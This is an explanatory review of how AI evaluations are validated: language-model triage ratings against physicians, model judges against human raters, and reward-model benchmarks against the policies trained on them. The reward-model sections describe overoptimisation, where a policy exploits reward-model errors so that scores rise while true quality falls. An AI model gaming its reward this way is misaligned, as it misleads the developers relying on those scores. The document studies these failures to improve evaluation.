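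Weighted kappa also penalizes overrating and underrating urgency equally, although missing an emergency is usually much worse than seeing a patient too soon. On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did. But when asked who needed admission to hospital, GPT-5 Instant selected fewer than 25% of the patients whom the physicians admitted, while Qwen selected about 79% but also many whom the physicians sent home. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were.

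Repeatability is less of a problem than it was in July 2024, at least when researchers ask models for one decision at a time. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, found that most current models repeat their choices almost perfectly, even on dilemmas that divide physicians. For such models, P is close to 1 before anyone supplies examples, so the ACI reduces to the change in agreement. Some researchers now report repeatability as a separate outcome. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, assess it alongside accuracy and safety in six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

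Other recent studies use more than the physician's label to evaluate triage. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), clinicians rate a triage tool on several qualities, including whether it asked enough questions, so a tool can lose marks for a poor interview even when it reaches the right level. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, compare a model's urgency levels with expert consensus and with the severity revealed by the patient's later course. The Thessaloniki study has only the physicians' levels, so it cannot show how often a model was right and the physician wrong.

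## Language-model judges compared with human raters

A short program can check a model's triage level against a physician's, because the level is one of five numbers, but no such program can check a page of advice or a summary of a patient's notes. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, but two good answers may have few words in common. People can grade such answers, but they are slow and must repeat the work for every new model. Researchers therefore often use a second language model, called the model judge. It may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference.

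Most researchers justify using a judge by having both people and the judge label a sample of the answers. If the two agree well enough, the judge labels the rest. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, followed these steps for chatbot replies to users with psychosis. They turned 16 clinical case descriptions into messages, collected replies from four models, and consulted clinicians on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion. Two people applied the criteria to all 64 replies, making 448 decisions each. These two raters agreed with a kappa of 0.80 and then settled their disagreements by discussion. Compared with the resulting consensus, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56, and a majority vote of the three had 0.74.

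Gemini's kappa of 0.75 measures its agreement with the consensus, while the human 0.80 measures the two people's agreement with each other. Whenever the two people disagreed on a yes-or-no question, the consensus matched one of their answers. On average, each person therefore disagreed with the consensus only half as often as with the other person, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.90. That is a fairer comparison for Gemini than 0.80, although the two people had an advantage because they made the consensus themselves.

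### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

The best-known early validation of language-model judges is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. The researchers compared GPT-4's judgments with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from the website. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, and the researchers concluded that a strong model could stand in for human voters.

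"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports several biases in language-model judges. When GPT-4 was given two similar answers in both orders, it reached the same verdict only 65% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 did worse, usually favouring the first answer. The paper proposes asking twice and counting a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. To test for a bias towards length, the researchers took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time and GPT-4 9%. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials, including one to an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. With a reference solution in the prompt, it accepted wrong answers in 3 of 20.

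### Correlation and agreement

A judge that gives scores can be required to match people's scores or only their ranking. Han and colleagues tested for both in the Judge's Verdict benchmark, which compared 54 models with people on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Three trained annotators checked each answer against a reference and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. The first requirement, which 36 models met, was a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 between the judge's scores and the average human score.

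Suppose people score four answers 4, 6, 7 and 9 out of 10, and a judge that is always one point harsher scores them 3, 5, 6 and 8. The correlation is exactly 1, yet none of the scores match. Kappa is −0.07, because chance alone would produce one match in 16. Weighted kappa, as used in the Thessaloniki triage study, penalizes small differences less than large ones, and here it is 0.87. This judge would measure the difference between two chatbots' average scores perfectly. But if the pass mark were 6, it would fail the second answer, which people passed.

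The second step of the benchmark therefore uses kappa. Han and colleagues calculate it between the judge and each annotator, average the three values, and compare the result with the kappas between annotators, which average 0.801. They express the comparison as

z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

where μ_human and σ_human are the mean and standard deviation of the three kappas between annotators. They call a judge human-like if z is between −1 and 1. Above 1 they call it super-consistent, because it agrees with people more than people agree with one another. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like and four super-consistent. The nine that failed at this stage included GPT-4o and a chat version of GPT-5, with kappas of 0.73 and 0.72.

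These categories are less reliable than the kappas behind them. Qwen3 30B has a kappa of 0.780 and a z of −0.04, and Llama 3.1 70B has a positive z with a kappa of 0.798, so the published scores must use a human mean of about 0.78 instead of 0.801. These scores also imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.025. With that standard deviation and a mean of 0.801, only 13 models would be human-like and none would be super-consistent. The standard deviation is calculated from only three numbers, and it seems to vary from model to model, since GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a kappa of 0.806 while Bagel 34B counts as super-consistent with 0.804. It is safer to say that the best judges had kappas of about 0.81, close to those between the annotators.

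### The alternative annotator test

Research teams usually face the more practical decision of whether to pay another annotator or use the model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test for this decision that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 labelled items.

Suppose the annotators are Ana, Ben and Chloe. The test first sets Ana aside and checks, item by item, whether her label or the model's agrees better with those of Ben and Chloe. Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and ρ_human the share on which Ana does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model wins against Ana if the data show, at the usual level of significance, that

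ρ_model > ρ_human − ε

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the model. The test then does the same for Ben and Chloe, with a correction for running several tests. A model that wins against at least half of the annotators may replace one.

The result can depend on the allowance ε. Suppose Ana and the model tie on 80 of 100 items, Ana does better on 12, and the model does better on 8. Then ρ_human is 0.92 and ρ_model is 0.88. The shortfall of 0.04 is significantly smaller than 0.2 (t = −3.6) but not significantly smaller than 0.1 (t = −1.3). Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd-workers, because experts cost more. A model with this shortfall could therefore replace a medical specialist but not a crowd-worker. The larger allowance may make financial sense, but it lets a model pass without being as good as the expert it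 replaces.

They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some prompt. The exception was the MT-Bench data, on which GPT-4 had seemed to reach the human level in 2023. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time, and pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time. These rates are lower than the 80% found in 2023, probably because a third label, for ties, gives more room to disagree. Most items had only about two expert labels, and setting one expert aside usually left a single label for comparison, so a failure is weak evidence that the models were worse than the experts.

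The test also requires the same group of annotators to label all the items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and the mixed one. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement, 1 − α, by at most 10%. If the all-human alpha is 0.72, for example, it may fall by no more than 0.028.

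Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each judge's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed when rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61. One image dataset has known correct labels, which allowed a check of the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person on this dataset, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

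### Levels of agreement in recent studies

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies published up to February 2026 and summarises agreement with human experts for the studies that reported one of three common measures.

| | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

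A median kappa of 0.78 is high, but it comes from ten studies, and researchers whose judge did badly may have been less likely to publish. Individual results also depend on the choice of target. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first standard is very lenient because when experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after the researchers altered them. A validation sample of ordinary cases would not have revealed this weakness.

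Judges can also disagree with one another. In the study by Liu and colleagues of small models grading medical answers, kappa between pairs of judges averaged only 0.118, even though agreement rates reached nearly 98% on one lopsided label. On whether an answer advised the patient to see a doctor, the Llama and OLMo judges agreed only 16% of the time, because Llama labeled nearly every answer yes. The choice of judge can reverse a finding. On one set of answers, OLMo's labels implied that patients who wrote with little detail were told to seek care more often than those who wrote with more detail. Qwen's labels implied the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. The study had no human labels, so it does not show which judge was best.

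Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with about 62% of votes in 10,000 everyday chat comparisons from Chatbot Arena. This is well below GPT-4's figure from 2023, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much newer. A likely reason is that Arena voters follow their own tastes. In most of the datasets of human choices between generated outputs that Omar and colleagues used, the human alpha was below 0.2. Each Arena vote comes from the one user who asked the question, so the data contain no second vote to show how predictable the first was.

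### Human agreement as a yardstick

Agreement between people roughly indicates how hard a task is. A judge with a kappa of 0.6 is doing badly if people reach 0.9 with one another, and well if they reach 0.5. The human figure is not an upper limit on a judge's score.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two people then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions, while a judge that is always right agrees with each person on 90%, because only the person makes mistakes. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the annotators' majority label does at least as well as every annotator on every item in their test. Real judges sometimes exceed the human figure too. In 49 of the 71 passing cases that Omar and colleagues report,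 replacing a person with the model raised the panel's alpha.

A judge's score also depends on whether it is compared with one person or with a majority. The majority of three such people is right on 97.2% of questions, and a fourth person of equal skill would agree with that majority on about 88%. A judge of the same skill would also score 88%, which would look superhuman because two people agree with each other on only 82%. Studies often compare these two figures. The alternative annotator test avoids the problem by scoring the model and a person against the same labels from the remaining annotators.

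The same reasoning applies to the Arena votes. If 70% of users preferred one reply and 30% the other in every comparison, two users would agree 58% of the time, and no judge could match more than 70% of individual votes. DeepSeek's 62% would then be above the rate at which users agree with each other and not far from the maximum. If users agreed with each other more often, 62% would be a poor result.

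A judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other may make fewer careless mistakes. Han and colleagues point out that it may instead miss subtleties that give people good reason to disagree. Kappa cannot distinguish between these explanations. Results on the image dataset with known labels support the first, but each picture in that dataset has only one correct label.

### Biases shared by judges and raters

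The calculation above assumed that people make independent mistakes. If they share a bias, agreement can favour the wrong judge. For example, if people sometimes choose a worse answer because it is longer, a judge with the same bias will outscore one that always picks the better answer. A team that validates both judges against these people's labels will keep the biased one, and adding more raters who share the bias will not help. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the annotators.

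Detecting such a bias requires cases where the right answer is known in advance. The padded lists of Zheng and colleagues are an example, since the longer version adds nothing new. They gave these pairs only to model judges, but a team could also give them to its human raters to see whether both groups prefer the longer version.

If the judge has a bias that the human raters don't share, comparing its verdicts with theirs can reveal it, but the agreement rate alone may not. Suppose people like two chatbots equally well, so that each wins 50 of 100 comparisons, and the second writes longer answers. One judge disagrees with people on 20 comparisons, ten in each direction, so its verdicts also produce a tie. Another disagrees on 20 comparisons and favours the longer answer in all of them, so the second chatbot wins 70 to 30. Both judges agree with people 80% of the time. For comparing chatbots,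 the direction of the errors matters more than their number, and a validation study can report it using the same labels. The direction matters even more when developers use the judge's scores to train a model.

Li and colleagues describe a similar risk when the judge comes from the same family as the model it grades, because both may have the same gaps in knowledge. Human experts without those gaps can catch the resulting errors if the validation sample contains enough of them. Reese and colleagues used judges that had not written any of the replies, to avoid the related problem of judges preferring their own.

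### When the human labels are the quantity of interest

Using a judge that copies human biases is reasonable when the purpose of an evaluation is to predict what people would say. If a company wants to know which of two chatbots its users will prefer, and its users like long answers, a judge that ignores length will give the wrong forecast. Omar and colleagues argue that for many tasks, such as rating the quality of a response, no truth exists apart from human judgement, so human judgement defines the correct label. On this view, the judge should reproduce people's preference for length.

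For such purposes, the judge does not have to agree closely with people. Gao and colleagues estimate the average human label by correcting the judge's labels with human labels on a random sample. In a simple version, the biased judge from the example above compares the two chatbots 10,000 times and gives the second one 70% of the wins. The team then asks people about 500 of these comparisons, chosen at random. If the judge gave the second chatbot 70% of the wins in this sample and people gave it 50%, the team subtracts 20 percentage points from the judge's overall figure. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise, so the team needs more human labels, but it does not bias the estimate.

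Gao and colleagues refine this by collecting human labels more often where those labels are hard to predict, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. On the Arena data, they needed about 870 human labels to estimate DeepSeek's agreement rate with an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. The intervals remain valid even if researchers monitor the results and stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Using a judge this way is safer than the usual practice of validating it on one sample and then trusting all its later labels, because the human checks come from the same comparisons as the estimate.

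The defence does not apply when labels are used to measure something other than preference. A user who votes for a wrong solution to a mathematics problem has expressed a preference, but the solution is still wrong. In the psychosis study, the human labels matter because they are meant to indicate which replies would harm a patient. If the clinicians were mistaken, a judge with a kappa of 1 would repeat their mistakes on new replies.

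Even when the goal is to match human labels, a team has to decide whose labels to use. Omar and colleagues tested judges on chatbot conversations that people of different ages, ethnic backgrounds and levels of education had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all raters' labels. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 demographic groups, because the other three failed among Latino raters.

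## Reward-model benchmarks: accuracy on pairs and what optimisation does to it

If a model judge makes a mistake while comparing two chatbots, one of them gets a better result than it deserves. Mistakes do more damage when developers train a chatbot on the scores, because training makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not the scores were right. These scores often come from a reward model, which is trained on comparisons made by people or by other models to take a question and an answer and output a single number. Benchmarks for reward models report how often these numbers agree with a target. Developers mainly want to know how good a chatbot will be after training on the numbers, and agreement has turned out to be an unreliable guide to that.

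### From comparisons to scores

The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Most reward models connect these choices to scores through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that people prefer A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

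The probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 0.73 when A scores 2 and B scores 1, and also when they score 12 and 11. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average loss, where the loss for each pair is −ln P(chosen over rejected). The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. If 70% of raters prefer A and 30% prefer B, the best fit is a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

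Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), repeatedly samples answers and changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and often add a penalty to keep it from moving too far from its starting point.

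To test a reward model, researchers take pairs that it has not seen and calculate

accuracy = (pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Accuracy on pairs is the rate at which a reward model agrees with whoever labelled the pairs, and it ignores the size of the score differences. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy with one wrong word, which named a different quantum effect. This counts as a success, although the difference is only 0.01. The same model gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong explanation.

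### RewardBench and its successor

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, in 2024. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), it has 2,985 questions with two answers each, covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs contrast working code with faulty code, and others a refusal with a compliant answer. Random scores would give an accuracy of 50%.

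*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. About 70% of its 1,865 questions are unpublished questions from real users, whereas most earlier benchmarks reused questions from tests of language models. In five of its six domains (factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. A reward model succeeds only if it gives the right answer the highest score, so chance level is 25%.

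The sixth domain contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among the right answers. Otherwise, training would push a chatbot towards always giving the same right answer, such as "red".

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of that drop may come from the format alone, since RewardBench 2 has questions with four answers instead of pairs. If a reward model gets 90% of pairs right, it scores the right answer below each wrong one 10% of the time. On questions with three wrong answers, it would then fail to rank the right answer first 10% to 30% of the time, depending on how much the errors overlap. The same skill could therefore produce any score from 70%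 to 90%. The best model in the published results scored 84.1% overall but 66.3% on precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

### Two reward models with 98% accuracy

Accuracy counts every pair equally, but best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning depend mostly on the answers that score highest. A set of 100 answers to one question, with a true order from worst to best, contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Reward model A scores the worst answer highest and ranks the other 99 correctly. It is wrong on the 99 pairs that include the worst answer, so its accuracy is 4,851/4,950, or 98.0%. Reward model B reverses the order of the 14 worst answers and ranks the rest correctly. It is wrong on 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, so its accuracy is 98.2%.

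If developers score all 100 answers and keep the top one, they get the worst answer with A and the best with B. A does well with smaller samples, but only up to a certain size. The table shows the average quality of the answer each model picks from n answers drawn at random, on a scale from 1 (the worst of the 100) to 100 (the best).

| Answers sampled (n) | Picked by A | Picked by B |
|---|---|---|
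| 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| 9 | 82.9 | 90.9 |
| 16 | 80.1 | 95.1 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 99.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 100.0 |

A larger sample is more likely to contain the answer that A overrates. The benefit of having more good answers to choose from outweighs this risk only up to about nine answers. At n = 50, choosing with A is no better than picking at random. Researchers call such a decline overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it.

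The RewardBench 2 format separates the two models slightly better than pairs do. If each question used four randomly chosen answers from the 100 and counted the best as right, A would fail whenever the worst of the 100 was among them, or 4% of the time. B would fail only if all four came from the bottom 14, about once in 4,000 questions.

### Error and regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, distinguish the error of a reward model, which accuracy measures, from the regret of the policy trained on it. Let J be the average true reward of a policy's answers. Then

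regret = (J_best − J_trained) / (J_best − J_worst)

where the best and worst policies are those within a given distance of the starting model. Regret is 0 if training on the reward model produces the best available policy and 1 if it produces the worst.

In one simple case, accuracy determines the damage. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for lucky noise, so the chosen answer is usually less good than its score suggests. This is the regressional Goodhart effect. If the true reward has variance σ_r² and the noise has variance σ², the fraction of the promised gain that is real is

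d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

Wen and colleagues calculate the relation between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has a closed form, d = sin²(π(accuracy − ½)). At 75% accuracy, d is 0.5, which means that half the predicted gain is real. At 90% accuracy d is about 0.90, and at 98% it is 0.996. With noise of this kind, harder optimisation brings smaller gains than the scores predict but never makes answers worse. Reward model A has an accuracy of 98% but still gives the worst answer the highest score, because its error is not random noise and affects only that answer.

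*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem more generally. The theory assumes a fixed true reward and an optimiser that finds a policy that maximises the learned reward. Error is the average gap between the learned and true rewards on the data, divided by the true reward's range. Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. They also prove that similar problems remain when training penalises movement away from the starting model.

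The case of a single question shows how both results can hold. Let ε be the average error and D_min the probability of the rarest answer in the data. Maximising the learned reward leads to a wrong answer only if the reward overrates that answer or underrates the best one. Regret is at most the sum of these two errors, which cannot exceed ε/D_min. With 100 equally common answers, D_min is 0.01, so an average error of 0.001 limits regret to 0.1. Now let the true rewards run from 0 to 1, and let the learned reward be correct except that it gives the worst answer 1.01. The average error is only 0.0101, but the worst answer now scores highest, so the regret is 1. If that answer made up one in a million of the data, an average error of about a millionth would allow the same regret. A language model can write so many different answers that most have almost no chance of appearing in any test set,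 which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

These are worst-case results, so they do not show how often a reward model with low error fails in practice. But they explain why a test on ordinary answers can miss such failures. Training changes which answers the policy writes, and the new ones may be of a kind the test rarely included.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) describes a different way for an accurate reward model to fail. It proves that policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, learn very slowly when the policy's own answers to a question all get nearly the same score, even if the scores rank the answers perfectly. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can produce a better policy in the same training time. The paper proves this second result for simplified policies in which each answer has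 its own adjustable parameter.

A policy with only two possible answers is enough to see the effect. If it gives the better answer with probability p, the strength of the training signal is

p(1 − p) × (r(better) − r(worse))

and the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p) times the squared difference. With p = 0.5 and a difference of 1, the signal is 0.25. With a difference of 0.001 it is 0.00025, although the accuracy is 100% in both cases. A developer could fix this by multiplying all the scores by 1,000. That is less helpful if the policy almost never writes the better answer. With p = 0.001 and a difference of 1, the signal is about 0.001, because training has few good answers to reinforce. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and badly for another, which no benchmark can detect if it tests the reward model alone.

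### Training on reward models of known accuracy

Nobody can write down the true human reward, so Wen and colleagues used a reward model in its place. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, randomly reversing a different share of the labels each time. Each model served in turn as the true reward for the other nine. The researchers optimised a policy on every reward model and measured how much of the possible gain in true reward it achieved.

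Accuracy on the RewardBench data correlated with this gain at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Policies whose reward models had similar accuracy still performed quite differently. For some combinations of true and learned reward, true reward hardly fell as optimisation increased, as the random-noise theory predicts, but for others it fell clearly. Random label reversals are probably a mild test because they do not create a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

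Wen and colleagues also looked for better predictors of the outcome. Scoring five answers per question instead of two slightly raised the rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error hardly predicted the outcome, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.06 respectively. For PPO, which pushes the policy further, accuracy was most predictive when the chosen answers were among the very good ones. For best-of-n, it was most predictive when the pairs compared middling answers with poor ones.

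Frick and colleagues had people compare language models trained with different reward models. They selected nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and had each one rate 16 answers to each of 8,000 questions. They used each reward model's ratings to build a set of chosen and rejected answers, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without running reinforcement learning. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three models without this training, and collected 12,190 votes.

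The best of the nine reached an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, so users would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of direct comparisons. The original Llama model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models thus produced no measurable improvement, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. This does not show that higher RewardBench scores generally predict worse results, because all nine reward models had been selected for doing well on it, and small differences in score can easily rank nine similar models wrongly.

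The best predictor was accuracy on 16,038 pairs labelled by Arena users, with a correlation of 0.77. Agreement with people's ranking of 20 chatbots was almost no help, even though that ranking came from the same votes. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.80, when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which the reward model is weak. The 0.77 correlation is partly due to Arena users supplying both the test labels and the final votes.

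### The plateau in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on their benchmark with performance in both uses. For best-of-n, they sampled 16 answers per question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best one. A reward model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the performance of its chosen answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills.

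They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO on 17 reward models. It scored 54.1 on a set of nine tasks before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Eight strong models, matched to the policy | 55.5 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| One weaker matched model | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Three poor matched models | 6.1, 22.1, 41.4 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
| Three models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
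| Two models trained on different questions | 65.8, 67.1 | 58.5, 57.0 |

The eight strong matched models span 13 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them span only 1.2 points. The best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score of the eight. The benchmark did identify the poor reward models, one of which made the policy much worse than before training. Accuracy therefore seems useful for rejecting bad reward models but not for choosing among decent ones, at least with this policy and these tasks.

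The Llama-based reward models are a bigger problem for anyone who picks the top model on a leaderboard. They had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 reward models and did best at choosing among 16 answers, but the policies trained on them improved by at most 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should start from the same model family as the policy. They recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. Low reward variance on Tulu's answers could partly explain the small gains, since Razin and colleagues predict that reward models will suit some policies better than others.

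### Benchmarks designed to predict training outcomes

Some researchers have concluded that the test pairs are the problem and that better pairs would predict more. Liu, Yao and colleagues built RM-Bench to separate content from style. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs, so that the reward model could not succeed by recognising the stronger writer. Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average score, was right 89.0% of the time when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 74.7% when the styles matched. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, accuracy fell to 46.6%, below chance.

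RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the performance of policies trained by PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. This evidence is thin because it comes from only four reward models. The reported p-value of 0.07 is consistent with a calculation that used 12 data points, one for each reward model on each of three kinds of task, but results from the same reward model are not independent.

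*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can match an individual's preferences. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one written to meet the particular user's needs and the other to avoid them. Human raters gave the two kinds of answer fairly similar marks for general quality, but for meeting the user's needs they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. Gemini 3 Flash itself had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.94%.

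In the main test the reward models did not see the user's history, so any accuracy above 50% had to come from qualities that most people would like. The rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful in general, scoring 4.3 to 4.55 against 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen ones. An accuracy of 76% is therefore weak evidence of any ability to personalise. Accuracy fell when the models were given the raw history, but recovered when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely needs.

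Ma and colleagues also found that their benchmark predicted outcomes better than two earlier personalised benchmarks. Its rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.09 and 0.14 for the others. But the comparison used only six reward models, so a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual level. The policy also had only half a billion parameters. Like those of Frick and colleagues, the results favour test pairs that resemble the intended use, but they do not justify choosing a reward model by its benchmark score alone.

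### Discretion in the labels

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct. But annotators often work from broad principles, such as being helpful and protecting privacy, that do not always determine which answer is better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines alignment discretion as the freedom annotators have in applying such principles. Suppose a user asks for a colleague's home address to return a lost wallet. If one answer suggests leaving the wallet at the office reception and the other is a rude refusal, both principles favour the first or at least do not oppose it. If one answer explains how to find the address and the other declines, the principles conflict, and the annotator has to decide which matters more. If the two answers differ only in wording, neither principle favours one over the other, so the principles cannot explain the annotator's choice.

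A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs can partly measure how well it has learned the annotators' habits. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the principles all favour the same response in 500, favour different responses in 300 and favour neither in 200, and that annotators always choose the favoured response in the first 500. A reward model that applied the principles perfectly and guessed on the rest would score about 75%. To do better, it would have to learn how these annotators rank the principles and what wording they like. A score of 90% would show that it had learned these habits, and it might score much lower against a different group's choices.

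*SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior*, from Harvard's engineering school, reports that principles frequently conflict in widely used safety datasets and that annotators often override what the written rules suggest. The team, led by Flavio du Pin Calmon, also found large differences in how annotators, reward models and language models apply the same principles. It recommends documenting these choices and providing ways to review them, as legal systems do for judges' decisions. Comparison data normally omit the reasons for a choice, though some researchers now also train reward models on rationales.

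### Clinicians' preferences and clinical safety

Expert labellers are less likely to make plain mistakes, but their preferences can still differ from the quality a developer cares about. In *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues studied 18,685 comparisons by 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries. The clinicians chose between answers from 13 models without knowing which model wrote each one. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative scores for unsafe, misleading or inadequate content. Some models that the clinicians often preferred still gave harmful or inaccurate answers at substantial rates.

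*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger set of 26,804 comparisons from the same platform. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a negative mark for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second. Their preference scores were 0.82 and 0.73, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Gemini about 52% of the time. The difference in harm looks far larger than the difference in preference, but the models did not answer the same questions. Harmful or inaccurate content appeared in 38.2% of answers in pathology and 3.6% in reproductive health, so some of the gap in harm may come from the mix of cases.

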